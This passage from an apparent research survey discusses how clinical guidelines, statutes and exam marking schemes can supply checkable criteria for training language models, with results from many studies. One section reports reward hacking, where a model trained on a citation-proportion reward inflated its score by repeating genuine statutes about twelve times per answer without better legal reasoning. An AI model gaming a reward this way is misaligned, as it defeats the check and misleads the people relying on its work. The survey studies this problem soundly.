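The oncologists didn't always agree either. Two of them separately traced 11 of the patients through the chart, and the average match on treatment was 63.6%, or about seven of the 11. Eleven is too few for a reliable estimate, but disagreement anywhere near this level would be a problem for a reward. Both doctors used the same chart, so the differences must have come from how they read the record or applied the chart, and a program that encodes the chart perfectly wouldn't remove them.

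Unell and colleagues decided against using the treatment each patient received as the answer key, although it would have taken far less work, because real decisions also depend on the patient's preferences, which drugs are available, the hospital's own protocols and the doctor's experience. A model trained to predict those decisions would learn the effects of these factors along with the guideline.

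The models' own consistency was a cheaper source of information. A model was more likely to be right when it gave the same answer on repeated attempts. A classifier based mainly on this agreement separated right from wrong answers fairly well (0.804 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). This could help a developer decide which cases most need an oncologist's time. Using agreement as a reward would be riskier, since a model can be consistently wrong.

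### Running the rules instead of learning them

A language model may not need to learn a rule that can be written as a program. Lu and colleagues argue that the program should make the decision instead. In their system, MedDEx, a language model reads the patient's record and fills in fixed fields, a program applies the guideline to those fields, and the language model writes up the result. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 drafted the program's rules, and the researchers checked and froze them before testing.

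The baselines for MedDEx included asking the same model to apply the guideline directly and more elaborate methods, such as having several copies of the model discuss the case. MEGA-CDP, one of the benchmarks, has 7,458 cases based on 440 guideline trees and requires both a path through the tree and a conclusion. These are the results with Qwen3-8B.

| Method | MEGA-CDP conclusions (%) | MedGUIDE accuracy (%) |
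|---|---|---|
| Asking the model | 83.2 | 68.8 |
| Best of the more elaborate methods | 83.7 | 69.4 |
| MedDEx | 96.3 | 69.7 |

The gain on MEGA-CDP is large, but the comparison favours MedDEx because its rules came from the same trees that determine the correct conclusions. If the language model filled in the fields correctly, the program would almost always reach the right conclusion. There was almost no gain on MedGUIDE. Lu and colleagues explain that several options can remain after the program has run, and the language model still has to choose among them.

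A third benchmark, LungCURE, uses real lung cancer records and the plans that the patients' doctors wrote. In one experiment, the program and a language model received the same facts about each patient, including the correct cancer stage, and chose which of nine treatment situations applied. The program agreed with the doctors' plans 79.9% of the time, and the model agreed 59.5% of the time with its best prompt. Worked examples and voting over several attempts made the model worse. When it reasoned step by step, it matched the program on broad groups of situations (94.2% each) but fell behind on the finer distinctions.

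This supports running explicit rules as a program, but the program's results depended on the accuracy of the facts it received. When the researchers kept the program but replaced its structured fields with a free-text summary and the model's guess at the stage, agreement on the situation fell from 67.0% to 24.7%. No method identified the exact stage in more than 31.9% of cases. In one case, a competing system missed a positive lymph node and so recorded the wrong stage.

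Some reading errors affect the treatment plan more than others. Removing the program that calculates the stage lowered staging accuracy by 18.8 points but agreement with the doctor's final plan by only 1.3 points. Facts such as whether the patient has had surgery or whether the tumour has a particular mutation can determine the treatment even when the stage is slightly wrong.

The argument suggests that a developer could use a different kind of criterion in training, one that rewards a model for extracting the facts that the rules need, such as "records that one lymph node is positive". A program would then apply the rules. A grader could check these criteria against an annotated record and reuse them for any guideline that uses the same facts. Lu and colleagues didn't train any models, so their results only make this a reasonable idea to test.

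They also used models with only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and a larger or specially trained model might apply rules more reliably. GUIDER scored 82.5 on MedGUIDE, well above MedDEx's 69.7, but it used a larger model, trained on questions from the benchmark, and reported a weighted score. Training still seems to help, at least where the rules leave several options open.

### Finding the guideline that applies

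MedDEx received the right guideline for every case. Finding the right guideline would have been easy on MedGUIDE, where a small classifier that Li and colleagues trained matched patients to the correct chart 98% of the time. But each patient was written to fit one of 55 charts, and a real patient may fall under several guidelines at once, or none.

*Refining and Aligning Clinical Reasoning with Health Guidelines via Formal Constraints* (Fan, Cai and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with an invented patient. A 52-year-old man has had chest tightness on exertion for four days and wants to know whether he can go home after a normal first troponin test. He also has a sore calf and recently took a 13-hour flight. The normal test is reassuring about his heart, but the flight and the calf raise the possibility of a blood clot in the lung. Guidance on both conditions is relevant, and a model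 that looks only for the most likely explanation could miss the clot.

The VerClin system turns each piece of guidance into conditions that trigger it and conditions that exclude it. It then compares these with the facts in the conversation and marks each condition as supported, contradicted, both (when the evidence conflicts) or unknown. A clear exclusion overrides a match. If an unknown condition could change the outcome, a language model rechecks the evidence. Models acting as medical specialists then review the matches, and the system puts the highest-risk guidance first.

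The "unknown" value is important because patients rarely supply everything a rule needs. The invented blood pressure program, for example, needs an eGFR. If a programmer made it treat a missing eGFR as normal, it would recommend drug A to a patient who might need a specialist. A reward based on that program would teach the model to make the same assumption when it should ask for a kidney test.

VerClin scored 50.4 on the hard questions from HealthBench. The same answering model, GPT-5.2, scored 45.7 when given the five most similar pieces of guidance, and 40.4 with no guidance and its high reasoning setting. On HealthBench Professional, which covers conversations with clinicians, the three scores were 74.4, 69.9 and 46.9. On a third benchmark, VerClin tied with the simpler similarity search. VerClin's second check of unknown conditions added 8.7 points on HealthBench Professional, which suggests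 that much of the difficulty lies in deciding whether a patient's own words satisfy a formal condition.

None of this work tested published clinical guidelines, however. Fan and colleagues extracted their guidance from benchmark material, including HealthBench rubrics, and corrected the system using its failures on the benchmarks they tested. They describe the results as fitted benchmark performance. Guidance that began as rubric criteria is already short and specific, so it is probably easier to match to a patient than a full guideline is.

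The process can also take a lot of computation. Running a newer version of the matching step on the 1,000 hard HealthBench questions would have required roughly 36,000 more judgements by a language model, and the team stopped the run. In training, though, a developer would have to match guidelines to each question only once and could reuse the result for every response.

### Testing the checks on patients

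These studies measure agreement with a reference answer, a path through a chart, a doctor's plan or a rubric. None of them shows that patients would be better off. Bhatt and Zitnik write that clinical use of GUIDER would require clinician oversight and prospective validation, which means testing it on new patients as they arrive.

A useful trial would compare the rewards on real patients instead of benchmark questions. Researchers would train one copy of a model on answers from guideline programs and other copies on rubrics. Doctors would see new patients with help from a randomly chosen copy, and several other doctors, who didn't know which copy had helped, would judge each decision.

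The trial should include patients for whom the guideline's usual advice is wrong, perhaps because of a second illness. If every case were straightforward, a model that always follows the guideline would look as good as one that departs from it when appropriate.

Patient outcomes would be a stronger test than adherence to guidelines. High blood pressure would be a practical place to start, because researchers could measure blood pressure control and side effects within months, whereas differences in cancer survival can take years to appear. If the model trained on guideline programs followed guidelines more closely but its patients did no better, developers would have little reason to keep rewarding adherence, even if a program could check it accurately.

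## Law as a source of checkable criteria

Unlike a clinical guideline, which advises doctors, a statute binds everyone it covers, so developers can use law in training in two ways. It can be the standard for legal work, such as a memo that should cite the right provisions and apply them correctly. It can also be the standard for a model's own conduct, so that an AI agent keeping a company's accounts won't help the company evade tax. Most experiments so far concern legal work, and most use Chinese law, for which researchers can draw on a large public database of court judgments.

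Early projects relied mainly on answer keys. *Unilaw-R1* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) trained a model on multiple-choice law questions. A correct answer earned 0.9, while a grader's opinion of the legal reasoning could add at most 0.2. Later projects have tried to reward more of what makes legal work good.

### Style, elements and reasoning

Cai, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *LexReward*, worked with legal experts to break down the quality of a legal answer.

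| Quality | What it covers | What checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Style | Legal terms, emotive words, conjunctions, sentence length, stock phrases | Code |
| Elements | The people involved, the facts, the statutes, the decision | A grader |
| Reasoning | Order, completeness, correctness, repetition | Code if the task prescribes the steps, otherwise a grader |

The style checks measure how closely an answer resembles 1,000 real Chinese judgments. Sentences in those judgments average about 65 characters, for example, so an answer with much shorter sentences loses reward. The code counts legal terms but can't check whether the answer uses them correctly, so it covers style, which probably matters least to a client.

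For statutes, the grader gives the most credit to citations that include the law's name, the article number and the article's content. It is instructed to penalise unsupported content but is given neither a reference answer nor the text of the law, so it has to identify invented provisions from memory.

The researchers first used the rubric to choose between answers, without training a model on it. For elements and reasoning, they used it to pick the best of five answers from different models. For style, the task was to distinguish a real judgment from a model's imitation.

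| Method of choosing | Style | Elements | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance or average answer | 50.0 | 49.6 | 45.4 |
| Legal rubric | 79.0 | 60.3 | 47.8 |
| General reward model | 78.5 | 68.0 | 50.2 |
| Reward models trained on the rubric's rankings | 81.8 | 66.3 | 50.5 |

A general reward model with no legal criteria beat the rubric by almost eight points on the elements score, which averages five tasks. The rubric was slightly better at picking answers that cited the right statutory articles (79.0 against 76.0), but much worse on prison terms (33.1 against 49.8) and case analysis (39.4 against 64.2). The rubric seems to work best for content that can be listed in a checklist. It also often gave several answers the same score, which is one reason the team trained reward models on its rankings.

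Those reward models then supplied the reward for GRPO. Qwen3-8B's score on elements rose from 60.6 after fine-tuning to 66.7 after this training. Training with a reward for the correct final answer instead gave 60.9. The reasoning score rose only from 56.0 to 56.4. No run used the general reward model or the rubric's own scores as the reward, so the gain on elements could come as much from using a learned reward model as from the legal criteria behind it.

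### Citing the same statute again and again

Language models sometimes invent statutes, and checking whether a statute exists looks like an ideal job for code. Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs*, built such a check. The software extracts each citation and finds the real provision with the most similar text. The citation passes if the name and number match and the quoted content appears in the official text. The reward is a simple proportion:

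citation reward = genuine citations ÷ all citations

Suppose an answer is scored by the share of its citations that are genuine. If it cites three statutes and one is invented, it scores 2/3, or 0.67. If it then repeats the two genuine citations until they appear eleven times in total, it scores 11/12, or 0.92, even though the invented one is still there.

The trained model did much the same. The researchers started from a fine-tuned model and compared ordinary GRPO, which kept the citation reward throughout training, to a version that removed the reward once it stopped helping.

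| Training | Citation reward | Score for applying the right law | Citations per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 0.542 | 0.667 | 3.18 |
| Citation reward throughout | 0.934 | 0.669 | 12.46 |
| Citation reward withdrawn when it stopped helping | 0.761 | 0.681 | 4.27 |

With the reward on throughout, the model mentioned each correct and relevant statute almost five times on average, up from 1.2, but most of the increase was padding. Its ability to apply the right law hardly changed. The reward may have reduced invented citations, since multiplying the averages suggests that they fell from roughly 1.5 per answer to 0.8.

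Much of the reward hacking that Mahmoud and colleagues studied came from graders accepting answers they should have rejected. Here the check was accurate, but it counted the wrong thing. Counting each provision once would stop the repetition, but a model could still earn full marks by citing real statutes that are irrelevant to the case.

The citation reward was one of six extra checks in the wider project. The others covered formatting, citation format, writing style and whether the cited statutes supported the conclusion. The main reward compared the model's answers with what courts had decided. On a benchmark of Chinese judgments, the fine-tuned model scored 0.7667 before any reinforcement learning. Training on the main reward alone brought it to 0.7684, and adding all six checks at once gave 0.7671. The checks helped more when used one at a time, with each dropped after progress stalled,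 which gave 0.7718. Returning to the best version of the model so far after dropping each check raised the score to 0.7786. Detecting when progress had stalled required a separate set of cases with known answers.

### Criteria from decided cases

Most of these rewards depend on someone, usually a court, having already applied the law to the facts. This is easy to see in per-case legal rubrics.

*PLawBench* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has the largest set of criteria, about 12,500 for 850 questions on practical legal work in China. Thirty-nine legal experts worked on it, spending an average of three hours on each question. In the consultation tasks, the user leaves out a decisive fact and the model earns points for asking about it. A user might say they were "defrauded" when what happened doesn't meet the legal definition of fraud. In the case analyses, reasoning earns credit only if its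 steps come in a correct logical order.

In one example, a couple divorced, went on living together and won the lottery. An answer scored 76.5 out of 80 when graded without the rubric and 49 with it. Under the rubric, the answer lost marks for real omissions, including a missing provision on dividing joint property. But it also lost marks because it challenged a receipt on the ground of fraud and didn't discuss major misunderstanding, a different ground. A lawyer might reasonably argue only one. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that legal reasoning seldom has a single correct answer, but a fixed list of criteria favours the arguments its author had in mind.

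The best model, GPT-5.2, earned 69.7% of the points. All 24 models were much better at stating the facts than at citing the law, where the highest score was 53.6%. On consultations, the scores given by Gemini 3 Pro as grader had a correlation of 0.86 with those of human experts, compared with only 0.47 for GPT-5.1. A developer who used these criteria as a reward would need to test the grader on each kind of legal task. Shi and colleagues only tested models, but Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) have since used the benchmark for reinforcement learning experiments in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*.

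Scale AI gives its own account of training on legal rubrics, with a separate rubric for each case. In one example, a firm that counts shops' stock using its own equipment and software claimed West Virginia's sales tax exemption for "electronic data processing services". The court ruled against the firm because it found that customers were really paying for the counting. The rubric has criteria for stating that outcome, applying the exemption, explaining what the "true object" of the service was, and mentioning the court's discussion of the equipment.

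The criterion about the true object comes from the court's reasoning, and nobody could have written it from the wording of the exemption alone. The judgment therefore serves as the reference answer. This makes the rubric easy to check, but a model loses points for a good argument that the court rejected.

Scale AI reports that a small model improved from 71.8% to 79.5% after training on 51 cases, ahead of GPT-4.1 at 76.9%. It says the test set had 41 cases, but the percentages fit 28, 31 and 30 correct answers out of 39, which would put the small model one case ahead of GPT-4.1.

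Court decisions can also supply criteria less directly. In *LegalEvolver*, Yang, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained a model to search legal databases and predict the statutory article, charge and prison term in Chinese criminal cases. In one example, someone borrows a phone and runs off with it. Searching for the elements of fraud helps little, because the choice between fraud and theft depends on whether the victim meant to give up the phone.

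A language model wrote criteria for rewarding better searches by comparing successful and failed attempts at the same case. One criterion might require a search about sentencing to include the charge, the amount of money and any mitigating circumstances. A grader scored every search against these criteria, and the reward combined these scores with the accuracy of the final prediction. The system then revised the criteria using the latest attempts. The final model averaged 61.5, compared with 59.9 for a model trained on prediction accuracy alone.

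The model predicted the right article in 82% to 86% of cases, depending on the dataset, but the right prison term in only 22% to 26%. A number is harder to guess than a charge, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but the gap is consistent with statutes defining offences fairly precisely and leaving judges more freedom over sentences.

### Recognising breaches of the law

Law is also used as a standard for what AI systems do. *Context Reasoner* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses three laws: HIPAA, which protects medical information in the United States; the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law; and the EU's AI Act. It takes 6,348 cases with known verdicts from an existing benchmark and describes each as a flow of information, recording who sends whose data to whom and on what terms.

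The model was first trained to imitate reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. It was then trained with reinforcement learning, receiving a reward of 1 if its verdict on a case (permitted, prohibited or not applicable) matched the known verdict and 0 otherwise.

| Law | Before training (%) | After imitation (%) | After reinforcement learning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | 87.3 | 91.7 | 92.2 |
| HIPAA | 81.4 | 86.0 | 88.4 |
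| AI Act | 70.5 | 84.3 | 84.3 |

The paper reports a 17.64-point improvement over an older model, but reinforcement learning contributed only 0.93 points on average. The HIPAA test had about 43 cases, so the rise from 86.0% to 88.4% amounts to one more correct answer. The high GDPR scores are also less impressive than they look, because a model could score 78% by answering "prohibited" every time. Reinforcement learning helped more on a separate test of the facts, such as who had sent the data, raising accuracy from 71.8% to 75.3%.

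*Safety Compliance* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, built its cases from the text of the laws. The researchers arranged the AI Act and the GDPR as trees, with chapters branching into articles and points. For each path through a tree, DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote two situations involving an AI system, one that the law permitted and one that it prohibited. This produced 2,696 cases without using any court decisions. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on half of them, again with a reward for the right verdict, plus a small one for the right format.

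| Model | AI Act (%) | GDPR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 56.4 | 65.4 |
| After imitation | 63.7 | 75.7 |
| After reinforcement learning | 66.9 | 77.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, which wrote the cases | 59.0 | 64.0 |
| A model trained with the *Context Reasoner* method | 57.2 | 62.9 |

Guessing would score 50%. The training clearly helped, but the fourth row raises doubts about the labels, because DeepSeek-V3.1 often gave a different verdict from the one it had been prompted to write a case for. Three PhD students checked 100 of the cases and rated their fit with the law at over 95%, so the cases may just be hard. But the trained model might have learned to spot differences in how DeepSeek writes permitted and prohibited situations, which would be useless outside this test. The trained model scored only 54.4% on the AI Act's chapter of banned practices.

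The last row suggests that learning to classify one set of cases doesn't transfer well to another, even when both concern the same laws. Classifying cases is also very different from behaving lawfully. Both projects trained models to recognise breaches that someone else had committed, but didn't measure whether a trained model would refuse to commit one.

### Why align AI to law

The main argument for using law this way concerns who wrote it. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, point out that companies now write most of the rules for their own models, with little public input. In a democracy, laws ideally come from a process that is open to scrutiny and accepted as legitimate. Law also has long-established methods for balancing competing interests and applying old rules to new situations. The argument is weaker where a government is undemocratic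 or a law is unjust.

O'Keefe and colleagues make a related proposal, law-following AI. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) summarises it as the view that an AI agent should refuse to act illegally, even when breaking the law would serve the person it works for. The proposal is modelled on the law of agency, which covers people who act on behalf of others. An employee who commits fraud on the boss's orders is still accountable for it. Without a similar duty for AI agents, a company could use them to do what its staff would have to refuse.

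Kolt and colleagues describe law as a lower bound, since plenty of harmful behaviour is legal. They don't claim that developers can simply turn statutes into a reward, because someone has to decide which country's law applies, which areas of law to include and how to interpret them. Some legal concepts also fit AI systems badly. For example, many crimes require intent, and it isn't clear what would count as intent in a language model.

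Kolt and colleagues also suggest borrowing the methods lawyers use to interpret rules. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) develops this idea, arguing that law and alignment have the same structure and that techniques from one may work in the other. It cites a 2001 article in which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that the AI of the time couldn't reason legally because it could find similar cases but couldn't evaluate the principles that make a similarity matter. Current models can at least produce such evaluations, but building a reward also requires a way to tell which evaluations are right.

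### No vehicles in the park

Legal rules are difficult to turn into checkable criteria because their general words cover some cases clearly and leave others unsettled. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated this in 1958 with a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule obviously applies to cars, but its wording doesn't settle whether it applies to bicycles, roller skates or a toy car. Hart later called this feature of rules their open texture. More careful drafting can reduce the number of unclear cases but can't eliminate them, because nobody can foresee every case.

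Lon Fuller, another legal philosopher, replied that even the clear cases depend on a rule's purpose. He imagined local patriots who want to mount a working Second World War truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is a vehicle, but it is far from obvious that the rule should keep it out.

A grader given the criterion "no vehicle enters the park" would return a verdict even when the wording doesn't settle the case, as with a truck mounted in the park as a war memorial. Training would then reinforce that verdict, and the model would learn the grader's reading of the rule as if it were the rule itself. This weakens the argument that legal criteria are legitimate because a legislature chose them, since the interpretation used in training comes from a language model.

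Law is still usable as a reward despite its open texture, since most everyday situations fall within the core of a rule's meaning. How much open texture matters depends on where the training cases come from. People rarely go to court over a point that is already clear, so court judgments probably overrepresent borderline cases. Cases that a model invents to illustrate a provision are likely to overrepresent clear ones.

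Legislators also leave some questions open deliberately. Legal theorists distinguish rules, such as a speed limit of 50 km/h, from standards in a narrower sense than the one used so far, such as a duty to drive with "reasonable care". In an influential 1992 article, the legal economist Louis Kaplow distinguished the two by when their content is set. Lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, while courts fill in much of a standard's content afterwards. Rules therefore take more work to write than standards but less to apply.

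Code can check whether a driver broke a speed limit, but someone has to decide what reasonable care required on a particular road in particular weather, perhaps slowing to 30 km/h in fog. This amounts to writing a rubric for each case. Kaplow thought rules were worth the extra work of writing them in advance when the same situation comes up often. By the same reasoning, it would be worth a developer's time to work out detailed criteria for common questions, such as whether a tenant gave enough notice, but not for every unusual claim of negligence.

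### A deadline that depends on judgement

Many provisions mix rules and standards. Article 33 of the GDPR, which governs when a company must report a data breach, looks like one of the easiest to check because it contains a number.

| Requirement | What checking it involves |
|---|---|
| Notify the competent authority | Code can compare the recipient with the correct authority, once someone has identified it |
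| Do so within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach | Code can count the hours, but someone has to decide when the company became aware |
| Act "without undue delay", and meet the 72-hour limit "where feasible" | A judgement about what the company could have done sooner |
| No duty to notify if the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk | A judgement about possible harm |
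| Give reasons if the notice is late | A grader can see whether there are reasons, but their adequacy is a matter of judgement |

Suppose a clinic's receptionist reports a missing laptop at 9 a.m. on Monday. At 3 p.m. on Tuesday, the IT staff confirm that it held unencrypted patient records, and the clinic notifies the authority at noon on Friday. The notice met the 72-hour deadline if the count starts on Tuesday (69 hours), but missed it if the count starts on Monday (99 hours). European regulators advise that a company is aware of a breach once it is reasonably certain that the breach has compromised personal data. That guidance supports counting from Tuesday, but "reasonably certain" is itself a standard, and the clinic may have been too slow to investigate.

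If a reward used only the 72-hour rule, someone would have to enter the starting time, which would already settle the disputed question. A criterion could instead reward the model for finding the dispute, by requiring the answer to say that the deadline depends on when the clinic became aware and to calculate it for both possible times. A grader could check this without deciding who is right, much as PLawBench gives points for asking about a missing fact. However, a client eventually needs advice, and a model that earned points for every doubt it raised would probably raise too many.

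### Testing rules and standards separately

An experiment on legal work could test whether open texture is the main obstacle. Researchers would sort legal questions by whether they depend on a rule or a standard. They would then train one copy of a model on criteria from statutes alone, another on criteria from court decisions, and a third with a general reward model like the one that beat LexReward's rubric. The test would use cases decided after training finished, and practising lawyers would compare the answers without knowing which copy wrote them. For questions that depend on a standard, the reviewers should include lawyers who usually represent opposite sides, such as landlords and tenants.

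If open texture is the problem, the copy trained on statutes should keep up on deadlines and thresholds but fall behind on reasonable care. If it fell behind on both, the problem would be something else, perhaps finding the provision that applies.

Law as a standard for conduct needs a different test, in which the model has to act. Researchers could give AI agents tasks that are easier to finish by breaking the law, such as selling a product whose faults the seller must disclose. They would then compare how often agents trained on legal verdicts and agents with only ordinary safety training broke the law. The tasks should also include lawful requests that sound illegal, because an agent that refused every task would never break the law.

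## Marking schemes as a source of checkable criteria

A marking scheme is written for one question and already assigns marks, so it avoids much of the matching and weighting that statutes and clinical guidelines require. How easily it converts into a reward depends mainly on whether it awards marks for separate points or for the overall level of the work.

### Points and levels

*The usefulness of detailed marks within the levels of levels-based mark schemes* describes three kinds of scheme. Objective schemes cover answers of a word or two and work like a verifiable reward. Points-based schemes list statements or ideas and give a mark for each one the answer contains. Levels-based (or level-of-response) schemes describe several standards of work, each with its own range of marks.

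Suppose a science question asks how sweating cools the body, for 3 marks. A points-based scheme might offer one mark for each of these points, up to a maximum of three:

- glands release sweat onto the skin
- the water in the sweat evaporates
- evaporation needs heat
- the heat comes from the body

Each point can become a criterion almost word for word. The only complication is the maximum, since Biological Sciences Review's *Levels of response questions* notes that these schemes often list slightly more points than there are marks:

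reward = (points made, up to 3) ÷ 3

Exam research supports treating the points separately. *Mark scheme features associated with different levels of marker agreement* found that, for questions worth up to 10 marks, examiners agreed on the total about as often as they would if each mark came from a separate one-mark question. For example, if two examiners agree on 95% of one-mark questions, they should give the same total on about 78% of five-mark questions. Agreement was lower when a scheme listed more valid points than there were marks.

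Now suppose an English question asks how a writer makes a storm seem frightening, for 8 marks. A levels-based scheme might look like this:

| Level | Marks | Description |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7–8 | Perceptive comments, well-chosen quotations |
| 3 | 5–6 | Clear comments, relevant quotations |
| 2 | 3–4 | Some comments, some quotations |
| 1 | 1–2 | Simple comments, few quotations |

Examiners choose the level that best fits the answer, then a mark within it. An answer with perceptive comments but badly chosen quotations doesn't match any one level. In its marking scheme for *GCSE English Language 8700/1*, a paper students in England take at about 16, the exam board AQA tells examiners to let strong performance in some aspects compensate for weaker performance in others. The examiner still decides how much a perceptive comment makes up for a poor quotation.

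To turn the table into a weighted sum, a developer would have to fix that exchange rate for every answer. The criteria would also be hard to check, because the wording alone doesn't define the boundary between "clear" and "perceptive". A grader could read the whole table and return a single mark, as in the most successful version of *Rubrics as Rewards*, but the reward would then depend on how the grader interprets "perceptive".

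### How far examiners agree

Exam boards check their examiners by slipping in answers that senior examiners have already marked, typically about 5% of the total. *Marking consistency metrics*, a report by Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira for England's exam regulator, Ofqual, analysed 16.4 million marking decisions from 2017, nearly all of them from these checks. It estimated that the probability of students receiving the grade that the senior examiners' marks would have given them ranged from 0.96 for a mathematics qualification to 0.52 for one in English language and literature. The probability of being within one grade was above 0.95 for every qualification.

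Agreement on marks is a better guide for a reward than agreement on grades, because grades depend on where the boundaries fall. On six-mark questions, examiners in seven subjects gave exactly the senior examiners' mark at rates similar to the 46% to 75% found in international studies. They were within one mark at least as often as in those studies, where the lowest rate was 87%.

Sherwood, in *1 school exam grade in 4 is wrong. Does this matter?*, estimates from Ofqual's figures that about a quarter of all grades are wrong. "Wrong" is too strong, because Rhead and colleagues produced those figures by comparing each mark with a single official one, and experts can have good reasons to award different marks for the same answer. A student's grade can still depend on who marks the paper, and a model trained on a levels-based scheme would similarly learn one reading of that scheme.

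More recent figures are available only for disputed papers. Tes' *How many exam grades contain marking errors?* reports that reviewers found errors in 38.8% of the 513,045 exam components they re-examined after the summer 2025 exams. Schools usually request a review because they suspect a mistake, so the error rate across all papers is probably much lower.

### Why the text isn't enough

To find out why examiners disagree, Morin, Black and colleagues discussed 64 biology answers and 56 English answers with the examiners who had marked them (*A study of hard-to-mark responses*). The researchers chose hard-to-mark answers, so disagreement was much more common than in ordinary marking.

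In biology, the main difficulty was working out what the student meant, which affected 51 of the 64 answers. One student wrote "mindset" where the scheme required "psychological effects", and only some examiners accepted it. Other examiners made mistakes by looking for key words, such as giving a mark for "vasoconstricts" when the student had applied the word to the blood instead of the blood vessels. Language models that grade by topic make a similar mistake.

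In English, the marking scheme was too imprecise to settle 48 of the 56 cases. For example, examiners didn't know how to mark a persuasive piece that promised clean water for a small city for £500, because the scheme had no rule on whether claims had to be plausible. In practice, the principal examiner made the final decision. This person sets the standard for an exam paper and, according to Morin and colleagues, has to "embody" it.

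Exam boards don't expect the written scheme to be enough. Before marking, examiners attend standardisation, where they learn to apply the scheme by practising on sample answers. AQA (2022) describes its scheme as a working document. At standardisation, examiners discuss answers the scheme doesn't cover and decide how to mark them, and AQA's published *Mark scheme* (2024) includes the resulting amendments. For English, AQA also tells examiners to refer constantly to a set of sample scripts.

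Ofqual's *Quality of Marking Qualitative Research Study* (2014) reports that when exam boards moved standardisation online, examiners complained that they had too few chances to ask questions and clear up misunderstandings, especially about papers with long answers. A developer who gave a grader only the published scheme would therefore leave out part of the standard, especially in subjects like English. An obvious remedy would be to add marked sample scripts to the grader's prompt.

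Developers could also check the grader the way exam boards check examiners, by regularly giving it answers that experts have already marked. Experts would need to mark new answers as training went on, because the answers from the model being trained would change and the grader might start making different mistakes.

### Training a model to mark

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EDIT*, tried to train a model, Qwen3-8B, to apply marking schemes more faithfully. Two of the researchers work at AQA. They gave the model the question, the scheme and the student's answer. The main data were anonymised GCSE science answers marked by trained examiners, including 10,159 biology answers to 12 questions for training. A second dataset came from Chinese exams in history, geography and physics.

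The first phase looks for where the model's reasoning goes wrong. After each step, the software calculates the average of the possible marks, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. If the correct mark is 4 and this average drops from 3.8 to 2.6, the latest step is probably at fault. In the paper's example, the model rejects two correct phrases because their wording differs from the scheme's, so it awards only 2 marks out of 4. The model then rewrites the faulty step using a checklist of the points the answer earned. The researchers kept a rewrite only if it could lead to the correct mark, and fine-tuned the model on these corrections and on examples it had initially marked correctly.

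The second phase uses GRPO with a reward for getting close to the examiner's mark:

reward = 1 − (difference from the examiner's mark ÷ maximum mark)

A mark that is off by one on a six-mark question earns 0.83. A small penalty applies if the average strays too far from the correct mark during the reasoning, even if the final mark is right.

The table shows agreement with the correct marks on questions that weren't used in training. The measure, quadratic weighted kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and penalises large differences most heavily.

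| Grader | GCSE biology | GCSE physics | Chinese exams (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.524 | 0.456 | 0.727 |
| GRPO alone | 0.535 | 0.465 | 0.689 |
| EDIT, first phase | 0.548 | 0.472 | 0.781 |
| EDIT, both phases | 0.575 | 0.487 | 0.794 |

EDIT helped only modestly on the GCSE questions. On the new biology questions, the final model gave the exact mark 48.9% of the time, up from 46.0%, and came within one mark 84.0% of the time, up from 78.5%. These results cover only two new biology questions and three in physics, although many students answered each one. Wu and colleagues didn't report how often a second examiner would have agreed with the first.

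On the Chinese exams, Wu and colleagues looked at 73 cases where the first-phase model and a model trained with a rival method gave different marks. In 66% of them, the mistake was in choosing the final band or combining the credit, rather than in finding the evidence in the answer. The rival model also gave some credit to every physics answer that deserved none, so a model trained against a grader like that could earn rewards for worthless answers.

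Wu and colleagues also changed the marking schemes to test whether the models' marks would change accordingly. All the models responded fairly well when the marks for each level changed. When each point was worth twice as much, however, the first-phase model's marks moved only 29% as far as they should have, excluding answers it gave zero, and the untrained model's moved only 11%. Both models seem to have relied on their own estimate of what an answer was worth. With a points-based scheme, a developer can avoid this problem by asking the grader only whether each point is present and adding up the marks in ordinary code.

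### Schemes that models write for proofs

Official schemes exist only for questions set in exams, and many are not public. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, tested whether a language model could write marking schemes. They collected 145 problems from six mathematics competitions and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a scheme for each one from a reference solution. Each scheme listed the steps that earned marks, reasons to deduct marks and observations too trivial to earn any.

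During the method's development, two experts rated marking schemes from 0 (completely incorrect) to 3 (as good as an expert grader's). In one round, both gave 35 of the 36 schemes a 2 or 3. The most important fault was giving marks for stating a useful result without proving it or showing why it mattered. The experts judged about 85% of the final schemes to be reasonable and of high quality.

Experts then used the schemes to give each of 435 proofs by three models a mark out of 7. When more than one expert marked a proof, their marks were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time. The table shows how far language models' marks were from the experts' marks, on average, depending on what the models were given.

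| Grader | Problem only | With reference solution | With scheme | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 | 2.74 | 1.30 | 1.36 |
| GPT-4o | 3.00 | 2.37 | 1.83 | 2.20 |

A marking scheme helped every grader more than a reference solution did. It made the most difference to DeepSeek-R1, which gave proofs 2.6 marks too many on average without help and 0.4 too many with the scheme. Part of the benefit arose because the experts had used the same scheme. When Ma and colleagues gave o3 a newly written scheme instead, its marks moved further from the experts'.

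They also used the graders to choose the best of 16 proofs for each of 29 problems. Human experts gave the proofs chosen by the best grader, which combined five o3 runs, an average score of 4.14. Proofs chosen by a grader that only judged them correct or incorrect averaged 2.48, and perfect choices would have averaged 4.62. Partial credit is clearly useful for ranking proofs, but Ma and colleagues didn't use the grader in training. Among other weaknesses, it tended to give too many marks to proofs that followed the scheme's structure or used sophisticated methods, even when a central claim was false.

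### From marking to answering

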